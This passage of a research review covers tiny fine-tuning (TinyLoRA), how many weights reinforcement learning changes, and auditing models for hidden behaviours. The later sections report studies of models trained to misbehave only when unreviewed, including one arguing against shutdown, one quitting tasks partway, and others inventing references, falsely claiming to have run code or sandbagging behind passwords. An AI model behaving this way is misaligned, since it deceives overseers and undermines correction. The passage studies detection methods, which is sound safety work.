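W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

Morris and colleagues' own method, TinyLoRA, builds R from fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and trains only the amount v of each:

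W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Several weight matrices can share the same trained numbers. In a model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices per layer, sharing across all the matrices reduces the minimum from 560 trained numbers to one.

In a two-by-two example, one piece has size 5 and directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and P₁ is 1. The piece is then the matrix with rows (2.4, 1.8) and (3.2, 2.4). Setting the trained number v₁ to 0.01 adds 0.024, 0.018, 0.032 and 0.024 to the four weights, so one trained number changes every weight in the matrix. In a large model, 13 trained numbers can change nearly every weight in all the adapted matrices.

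### Accuracy before and after

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Morris and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the correct solutions more probable. Training one parameter raised accuracy from 76% to about 80%. Training 13 parameters raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

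In a second experiment, they trained on harder problems and tested the same model on six benchmarks, including the school competitions AMC and AIME. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
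| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87% of it. The AIME column is less reliable than the others because that test has only 30 problems.

The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment but 88.2% in the table, so training 13 parameters added either 15 points or fewer than 4, depending on the baseline. The table's figures for the untrained and fully tuned models come from another group's evaluation, and different prompts or answer-checking could explain the gap. If so, part of the 15-point gain came from adapting to the prompt or the expected answer format rather than from better mathematics.

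The gain also depends on the model. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and larger models needed fewer than small ones. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*. With four trained parameters, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500, while Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B had little left to gain, since even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's original training text may have included similar problems, which could explain its advantage.

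### Why 208 bits cannot hold the skill

Each of the 13 parameters is a 16-bit number, so together they hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes, enough for 26 characters of plain text. That is too little to store the additional correct answers. In a test of 1,000 problems, a rise from 76% to 91% means 150 more correct answers. If every answer is a whole number below 128, each takes 7 bits, and the list takes 1,050 bits.

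Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 7.6 billion weights can store about 15 billion bits, 73 million times the 208 bits that the 13 parameters can hold. The comparison is rough, because mathematical skill is not the same as factual knowledge. But 208 bits are clearly too few to contain the ability to read a word problem, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so most of that ability must already be in the frozen weights.

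Little information could have entered the model except through the trained parameters. The random matrices do not depend on the task, and U, Σ and V come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and kept the best, but that choice adds less than 3 bits.

The 208 bits therefore select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, some of which do mathematics better than the original. Kulkarni and colleagues selected a version without calculating gradients. They tried values for the trained numbers, counted how many problems the model then solved, and used the counts to choose the next values. Training four numbers this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 10.3 points, more than reinforcement learning did.

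A small adapter also limits how far training can overfit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove guarantees about accuracy on new problems. The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from counting the possible adapters. With b bits and n independent training problems, there is a 95% chance that accuracy on new problems of the same kind is below training accuracy by no more than

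√( (b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n ).

For b = 208 and n = 7,500, the formula gives about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If training could set all 7.6 billion weights freely, the formula would give a number far above 1, which provides no guarantee.

### A small update to a network that still runs in full

The whole frozen model still runs after fine-tuning, and its output depends on the old weights as well as on the few fine-tuned parameters. Fine-tuning so few parameters therefore doesn't show that only a small part of the network does the mathematics.

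Suppose the bracket network with ten hidden units had a threshold of 5 instead of 0.75. Units 1, 2 and 3 would still detect open brackets, but their signals add up to at most 3, so the network would always answer "no". Training only the threshold, which is a single parameter, would bring accuracy to 100%. Six of the ten units would still fire on the task, and one detecting unit would still be the smallest sufficient set. The number of trained parameters therefore measures neither the share of units that fire nor the share that is enough for the task. It shows only that the network needed very little new information to use what its units already detected.

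In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) measured which parts of a fine-tuned model account for its gain. Asiaee fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M, then ran the original and tuned models on the same questions and copied activations from the tuned model into the original. On general-knowledge and biomedical questions, copying the activations of just five attention heads or MLP blocks recovered more than 90% of the gain in the likelihood of the right answer. Changing every weight had therefore worked mainly through five components, whereas TinyLoRA's 13 numbers alter matrices throughout the model. Asiaee also trained LoRA adapters of equal size on different components. How well they performed did not depend only on whether those components carried the gain, so the best components to train may not be the ones that carry the resulting behaviour.

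### Why supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. Training 13 parameters this way raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K to only 83%, and training 120 raised it to 84%. The method worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to perform equally well.

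They suggest that the reason is how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A worked solution of 100 tokens might contain 100 bits that the model could not predict, and many of these concern wording or layout. The training objective gives every token equal weight, so a small adapter uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect the answer. In reinforcement learning, the only outside information is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most 1 bit per attempt, or 4 bits for the four attempts at a problem.

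Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each still give up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the adapter can hold. The total amount of information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Morris and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning separates useful information from noise. Behaviors that lead to right answers are rewarded repeatedly, while the effects of accidental differences in wording tend to cancel out over many attempts.

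This remains a hypothesis. The supervised training used solutions that the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that the result might change if the model trained on its own solutions. They also tested only mathematics. They tentatively suggest that the updates could be small because the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions, which are known to improve results on mathematics problems.

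### Eliciting a capability and teaching one

A latent capability is one that a model does not show by default but that can be elicited, or brought out, with little added information. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how few parameters need to be trained to do this. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For instance, if full fine-tuning raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, the smaller number would reach up to 60% and the larger number 78%. Across several kinds of task and model families, recovered performance followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

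A parameter count is only an upper limit on how much a model has learned, because an adapter that can hold 208 bits may absorb far fewer. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure of the information itself. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to n training questions. Both have the questions, the same model and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, so that an answer with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. Both then train their copies on that answer, and she encodes the second answer with the updated model, and so on. The excess description length (EDL) is

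EDL = (total bits sent) − n × L,

where L is the average cost, in bits, of a new answer under the final model. The formula subtracts what the model still can't predict after training, and the remainder is the information it absorbed that also helps with new questions.

Two hypothetical models must learn to answer addition problems with a number. The first can add but often replies with something like "a simple addition problem", while the second can't add. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 1/8, a loss of 3 bits, and end at about 87%, a loss of 0.2 bits. The first model learns what kind of answer to give from one example, whereas the second needs 1,000 examples, over which its loss per answer falls steadily.

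| | Can already add | Cannot yet add |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total bits sent | 3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8 | 1,000 × 1.6 = 1,600 |
| Final model's cost for as many new answers | 2 | 200 |
| EDL | 2.8 bits | 1,400 bits |

The two models would have the same accuracy as each other both before and after training, but measured by EDL, the second had to absorb 500 times as much information. EDL does not count memorised answers. If each label is chosen at random from eight options, sending 100 labels takes 300 bits. After training on them, sending 100 new labels still takes 300 bits, so EDL is zero.

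Information also accumulates differently. When a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge, a model may not generalise until it has seen nearly all of them. If each example shows one of 100 concepts at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified model of this case, the EDL gained per example rises as the examples come close to covering every concept, and they treat such a rise as a sign of teaching.

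EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model and the data. Learning the format of an answer also counts towards EDL, so the recommended practice is to score only the tokens that contain the answer. EDL can be low even when there is a large change on rare inputs. For example, a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions improves the average by only about 0.01 bits per question.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example recovered much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments tied the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. A dangerous capability that a model already has may therefore take little information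 to bring out, which matters for safety testing and is why some researchers use light fine-tuning to look for hidden behaviour.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

TinyLoRA restricts training to a few numbers by design. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, studied training that could change every weight. They compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, the share was 86% after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

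The changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix in the model, and the changes had almost full rank. TinyLoRA's corrections, by contrast, change nearly every weight but have very low rank. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, for example, a change to only the 1,000 diagonal entries alters 0.1% of the weights but can have full rank, while a rank-one correction can alter all one million weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with all the previously unchanged weights frozen. This produced almost the same model, with every weight within 0.0001 of its value in the first run. With one training algorithm, it scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% when every weight was free to change. As with a lottery ticket, the mask comes from a finished run. But the frozen weights keep their values instead of becoming zero, and the model can still use them for the task, so the mask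 only shows which weights were enough to train.

They attribute the small share of weights that changed mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions left 91.2% of its weights unchanged. Training on unfamiliar text with another method, usually classed as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged. The contrast that Morris and colleagues found between the two kinds of training may therefore be partly due to who wrote the solutions.

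### Rounding, learning rate and the pattern of changes

The percentages also depend on how computers store the weights. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate that a weight's stored value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

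In these reinforcement learning experiments, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but the updates were so small that about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. Standard training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes can accumulate. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes larger steps, so more of its changes show up in the bfloat16 values. Reinforcement learning became unstable in the experiments at learning rates above about 0.000005.

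Several other results support this conclusion. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), updates to 32-bit weights can change every one of them. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that the number of weights changed depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. AdamW, the usual choice, enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, which probably makes many of those steps large enough to survive rounding. Plain gradient descent, which does not enlarge them, changed far fewer weights and still performed competitively.

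In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding makes the changes look sparse. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also criticise how Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.0001, that ignores a change of up to 10%. With a test suited to bfloat16, they found that between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning.

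Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for where the visible changes occur. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along rows and columns. The extra overlap vanished when they rotated the original weights without changing the model's function, so the pattern depends on how the original training arranged the weights. They propose that reinforcement learning keeps each step close to the model's current behaviour, and that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers these small steps away from the directions with the largest singular values.

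Rounding and learning rate explain much of *how many* weights appear to change, and the arrangement of the original weights helps explain *which* ones do. Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that most weights received no gradient at all does not fit Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements. But Mukherjee's freezing experiment still shows that the model could do without the changes to the other weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that more weights change as training continues.

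### Random subsets work as well

The overlap between runs may mean that reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights, but it may not need those weights in particular. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen models and froze the rest. They did this with 20 different random selections, for mathematics and for sorting names alphabetically. Nearly all the selections did as well as full training or better, although any two had almost no weights in common. Training only the first or only the last layer did worse.

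They attribute this to the small number of directions in which a training step can usefully change the model's behaviour. If each direction involves nearly all the weights, almost any large enough subset can produce the same effect. Suppose, for example, that the behaviour depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights. Adding 0.001 to each of them raises the sum by 1, and so does adding 0.1 to any ten. The smaller subset needs larger steps, and Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher for the 1% masks than for full training.

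Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Yet only about 44 directions were estimated to matter for one task, so the theory doesn't by itself explain why 49,000 weights were too few. Training also collapsed more often with random masks than without them. TinyLoRA worked with only 13 trained numbers, though in a much larger model. Each of those numbers changes many weights together, along directions taken from the model itself, whereas training a randomly chosen weight changes only that weight. The number of trained parameters therefore means little unless we also know what each one can change.

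## Finding hidden behaviour by training a fraction of the weights

Developers test a model for unwanted behaviour mainly by sending it prompts and checking the replies. This can miss hidden behaviours, which appear only in contexts the testers are unlikely to try. Fine-tuning may help, since Donoway and colleagues found that bringing out a capability a model already has takes much less training than teaching it a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned a random fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, then checked whether the model picked it up more readily than controls did.

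### Searching for the prompt that triggers a behaviour

The usual alternative is to try a very large number of prompts. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour that automated searches found in six open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some searches used the model's internals to change prompts step by step towards a chosen behaviour, while others generated and tested prompts in bulk.

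Another language model judged each reply by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. Writing these questions was difficult because a search tends to find replies that satisfy them without showing the behaviour. For instance, an early list for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin. Some behaviours occurred in only 1% of replies to the prompts that triggered them, while others occurred consistently.

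A failed search is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, because a better search might find it. The method in *BLOOM-WILT* beat a standard automated auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and changed how the models ranked for safety.

### The procedure and its controls

Limited-parameter fine-tuning does not require knowing which context triggers the behaviour. It has four steps:

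1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, each a prompt with a reply.
2. Pick a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and freeze the rest.
3. Fine-tune for a fixed number of steps, usually 100, and regularly have a judge model score the replies to new prompts.
4. Repeat with other values of p, including 100%, and then with the controls.

Models differ in how fully they can learn a behaviour, so Kane and colleagues divide by the result of training everything. They call this ratio *recovered elicitability*:

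R(p) = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the parameters

If a model scores 30 out of 100 with 5% of its parameters trained and 60 with all of them trained, R is 0.5.

A single value of R means little without a comparison. One comparison trains control models of similar size, which apparently lack the behaviour, on the same examples. The other trains the same model on control behaviours that it is not thought to have. A hidden behaviour should give a higher R than either control.

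As with TinyLoRA, the share of parameters trained does not measure how much of the network produces the behaviour.

### Why the share must be neither too small nor too large

Suppose that 100 steps of training on a fraction p of a model's parameters push it towards a behaviour by 100 × p units. A model with the hidden behaviour needs a push of 3 units to show it openly, and a control needs 20. Training 1% of the parameters gives a push of 1, so neither model shows the behaviour. Training all of them gives a push of 100, so both do. Training 5% gives a push of 5, which separates the models because only the one with the hidden behaviour shows it.

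On this account, a small p works because it limits the total change to the model. A lower learning rate or fewer training steps might then have a similar effect, since Adewuyi and colleagues made up for small random subsets by raising the learning rate.

Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested this with LoRA adapters of ranks from 2 to 512. Here too, the effect was largest in the middle of the range, at a rank of about 50.

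### Five models that prompting could not tell from their controls

Kane and colleagues began with five model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property. Each was a version of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. One endorsed flawed arguments, one ignored dangers the user had mentioned, one stopped partway through a list of tasks, one argued against shutting down AI systems, and one recommended tempting short-term choices. Each had a control model that behaved well in every context.

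The researchers first tried ten prompting methods, collecting 100 replies per method from each model. Five methods supplied the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is". The other five had the model continue a report about an assistant with the behaviour. The organisms and their controls gave incriminating replies at indistinguishable rates.

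The judge counted only replies in which a model described or explained its behaviour. A tester who happened to tell the models that nobody was reviewing their replies would have seen the behaviour itself. The comparison therefore shows that prompting can fail when the tester doesn't know the trigger, but not that every prompting method would fail.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning used 450 examples of each behaviour, none of which mentioned missing review. With 5% of the parameters trained, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The gap was largest with 3–10% of the parameters trained for most behaviours, and with 10–50% for stopping partway through a list, which the researchers call laziness.

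An auditor may have no clean control model, so Kane and colleagues also trained each organism on all five behaviours. In four of the five organisms, training 5% of the parameters brought out the organism's own behaviour almost as strongly as full fine-tuning, but did not do this for the other behaviours. The comparison would have missed the fifth organism, the lazy model, because all five struggled to learn laziness from so few parameters, including the one that already had it. The researchers suspect that the format is responsible, because laziness means leaving items out of a list, while the other behaviours concern what the model writes in prose.

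The four successes may also overstate how well the method works on naturally occurring behaviour. The organisms had already been trained on many examples of the behaviour, which could make it unusually easy to bring back. *Narrow finetuning is different* raises a similar concern about experiments with implanted behaviours, which may be more salient than those that arise in ordinary training.

### Seven models from AuditBench

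The next test used models that another group, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), had built for *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that inspect or change activations did worse than the best prompting tools.

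Kane and colleagues started with 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B and used the ordinary Qwen3-14B as the control. They kept only the seven that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. The six they left out included models that flatter users or slant policy advice towards Russian interests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on behaviours that are weak or hard to judge.

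The 200 training examples for each model showed a related behaviour instead of the hidden one. One model invents references when a user asks for sources on AI safety. The responses in its examples added a wrong author to a paper whose details the user had supplied. Another model presents memorised test answers as a solution to an impossible programming task. The responses in its examples recommended copying from a forbidden answer archive to pass a puzzle checker.

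All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the control did, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the parameters were trained. So an auditor may not have to guess the hidden behaviour exactly, but a positive result also gives only a rough idea of what it is. It is not known how similar the training examples need to be to the hidden behaviour.

In this experiment and those on larger models, p is a fraction of a LoRA adapter's parameters. An adapter typically has at most about 1% as many parameters as the model, so 10% of the adapter is roughly a thousandth of the model's size or less.

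### Distress in Gemma and invented code runs in Qwen

Nobody implanted the behaviours in the last two experiments. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B contained strong expressions of distress, such as despair or harsh self-criticism, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a tester who asked only single questions would see little of this distress.

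Kane and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and two control models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, on distressed replies to puzzles. Gemma needed 15–25% of the adapter to match the level of distress produced by full fine-tuning. The controls did not reach their own fully trained levels with any share up to 25%.

They then varied the behaviour in the same Gemma model, using answers in Greek and constant references to birds as controls. They made the same kind of comparison with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user (after about a million attempts) or recommend hard drugs (after about 920,000).

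| Model | Behaviour in the examples | Score before training (0–100) | R with 5% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Distress | 15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answering in Greek | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mentioning birds | 0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | At most 1 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Lashing out | At most 1 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recommending hard drugs | At most 1 | 0.00 |

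Gemma's R of 0.89 overstates the recovery, because R doesn't subtract the starting score. Distress rose from 15 to 35 with 5% of the weights trained and to 39 with all of them trained, so R would have been 15/39, or 0.38, before any training. Measuring only the increase gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15) = 0.83. Full fine-tuning also peaked at 61 after 20 steps before falling back to 39, and 35 is far short of that peak. The contrast with Greek and birds holds under all of these measures, because both of those scores stayed below 1.

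The Qwen result is stronger evidence because all three behaviours started near zero and an independent search had already identified which one the model had. As p increased, lashing out first appeared at 10% and recommending hard drugs at 15%.

The experiment leaves other explanations open. Developers usually train models not to insult users or recommend drugs, and this training could make both behaviours slower to learn whether or not they are hidden in the model. One language model wrote the examples of invented code runs and another wrote those of the two control behaviours, so some of the difference could also come from how closely each set resembled Qwen's usual style.

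### What a real audit would add

Kane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, nor establish how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. False alarms are a particular concern because the best fraction p varied between experiments, and an auditor who tries seven fractions and reports the largest gap has seven chances to find one by luck.

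Each suspected behaviour also needs its own examples and training runs. A run on Gemma took about one GPU-hour. At that rate, testing 100 behaviours at seven fractions, on one target and one control, would take about 1,400 GPU-hours. A large developer could afford this, but someone would still have to choose the 100 behaviours.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Evaluators face a related problem with capabilities, because a model may do badly on a test of something it can do well. To find out which methods reveal how well a model can perform, researchers take models with a known capability that appears only when the prompt contains a password, and try to elicit that capability without the password.

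*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the missing performance when the task required a long answer, such as a program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less information. Training on only one type of problem also restored performance on other types.

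*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The researchers tested ordinary password-locked models and a second kind that is harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capability in both kinds, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked for the harder kind. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

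Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because of how the earlier researchers did it. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the activations. Theirs sets the activation's position along one direction to a chosen value:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v

Here h is the activation, v is the unit vector pointing from the average activation when the model underperforms to the average when it performs honestly, and t is the honest average's position along v. The formula replaces the activation's current position along v, h · v, with t.

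In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was −28 when the model was withholding its capability and +68 when it was not. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Adding 40 to the starting position would bring it only to +12 and appear to have no effect, and setting it to zero would also fall short. Setting it to +68 moves it past the point where accuracy rises.

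Across eleven password-locked models, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the missing multiple-choice performance, about the same as fine-tuning. It also worked on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and partly on a third. On coding tasks, it recovered at least 92% of the missing performance in three programming models but only 39% in a general one.

The original conclusion about steering was therefore too broad, but the new method requires recordings of the same model performing honestly. Two to five pairs of examples can be enough, and recordings from school science questions also worked for questions on hazardous biology. Evaluators could not get these recordings from a model that never performs honestly in front of them.

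The method also failed on the harder kind of model. On a released example, it seemed to recover 89% of performance when Le and colleagues looked only at the answer letter, but the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they required coherent text. On their own version of the model, the method recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, even though the model remained almost fully capable when given the password.

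### Can fine-tuning set an upper limit?

A model can do at least as well as it scores on a test, so prompting gives a lower limit on its capability. Some researchers argue that changing the weights or activations can provide an upper limit. Suppose a model scores 20% on a dangerous task when prompted and 35% after evaluators train it to do as well as possible. If the training brought out everything the model can do, no prompt in ordinary use should take it above 35%.

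The argument needs several assumptions:

- The training tasks must be similar enough to the dangerous task that a model withholding its ability on one would also do so on the other. A model could perform fully on nine tasks in the training set and hold back only on the tenth, which the evaluators use as the test.
- The training must reward the model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on poor examples left performance below its true level however many they used. This becomes a serious problem once a model can do better than the people who write the examples.
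- The training must succeed in removing the underperformance. The 19% recovery in Le and colleagues' experiment is a case where it did not.
- Users must not add anything that the evaluators left out, such as new tools, software that lets the model act as an agent, or a large amount of further training.

Reinforcement learning can reduce the need for good examples, because evaluators only have to recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the missing performance this way, provided that the model's first attempts were good enough, since training can't reward good answers that the model never produces.

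Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, which would raise its score above what it could have achieved before. The score would still be an upper limit on the model's original ability, but a less informative one. This problem is severe for behaviours, because enough training on blatant examples will make most models show almost any behaviour. Full fine-tuning would therefore give a high upper limit for both safe and unsafe models. Limited-parameter fine-tuning instead compares how much training each model needs to show the behaviour.

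### Behaviours nobody thought to suspect

An upper limit on one capability, or a negative result for one behaviour, is only weak evidence about other capabilities and behaviours. According to *Rare LLM behaviours*, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 had a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. An auditor might have detected this with limited-parameter fine-tuning, but only if they had thought to collect examples about goblins.

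Open-ended methods depend less on such guesses. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments was not told what each model was hiding, but it failed in 42% of runs even with its best tool. OpenAI uses AI systems to review millions of real conversations. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. Such reviews can reveal problems that nobody had listed, but only after users have run into them.

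An auditor who guesses the hidden behaviour correctly learns only that the model picks it up unusually fast. Limited-parameter fine-tuning doesn't identify the context that triggers the behaviour, so the developer can't tell from the result whether users will see it every day or almost never.

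## Neuron coverage in testing and unusual activity in use

Limited-parameter fine-tuning can only check for behaviours that an auditor already suspects. Another approach, which doesn't require a suspected behaviour, is to record which internal parts of the model the tests exercised and treat the rest as untested. Developers can use this record to decide where to add tests before release. After release, a monitor can raise an alarm when a request produces internal activity that never occurred during testing.

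### How neuron coverage works

The idea comes from ordinary software. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during its tests. If no test runs a line, the tests can't show whether it works. Neuron coverage applies the same measure to a network. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, trace it to DeepXplore, a testing system that Kexin Pei and colleagues published in 2017. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t,

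coverage(T) = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

A program runs only the lines that a given input requires, but a dense network computes every neuron on every input. Testers therefore have to decide how strongly a neuron must activate to count as used.

In the bracket network, six of the ten hidden units fire on the bracket texts, so coverage is 60%. Adding computer code to the tests makes units 7 and 8 fire too, which raises coverage to 80%. Units 9 and 10 never fire, so no set of tests can reach 100%. Low coverage can therefore mean either that tests are missing or that some units never fire.

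Tests may cover a unit without checking how it affects the output. Units 4, 5 and 6 fire on every bracket text, but the output depends on them only when the network chooses between English and French. The bracket tests cover these units without checking that choice. Code coverage has the same weakness. A line that divides a total by a count can run correctly in every test and still fail when the count is zero.

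### What coverage measures in transformers

Most research on neuron coverage has used image-recognition networks. Ren and colleagues tested seven versions of the measure on transformers with up to 7 billion weights, which classified, translated or summarised text. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens in a text before comparing it with a threshold. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable but can hide brief activations. A neuron that outputs 20 on one of 100 tokens and 0 on the rest averages 0.2, below all three thresholds in the study.

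Coverage depended largely on the threshold. With the same 5,000 texts, coverage of Llama-2 was 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. Another version of the measure counts only the neurons that exceed their highest value on the training data. By that measure, the texts covered 45% of Llama-2.

If coverage helps find faults, it should rise more when the tests include inputs that the model gets wrong. Ren and colleagues tested this by making small changes to the texts, such as misspelling a word. Some changes caused a wrong answer, while others left the answer unchanged. Adding either kind of altered text raised coverage. In models of Llama's type, the share of neurons exceeding their training maximum rose by 22.6 percentage points with the error-causing texts and by 21.8 points with the harmless ones. The difference averaged only 0.32 points across models and measures (0.28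 in another passage of the paper), which suggests that coverage rose almost entirely because the inputs were new.

Coverage was a much better guide to the diversity of a test set. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. Coverage was higher for the varied texts in 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure. It was also higher for texts from two categories than for texts from a single category, such as one type of news, in 30 of 33 cases. Most of the exceptions occurred with low thresholds, at which coverage was already close to 100%, or with measures of how neurons vary together.

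The last experiment used coverage to guide the search for errors. A program started with 1,000 texts and altered them at random, for example by substituting synonyms. It kept the altered texts that raised coverage and altered them again. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts caused a classification error.

| Guide for the search | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
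| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
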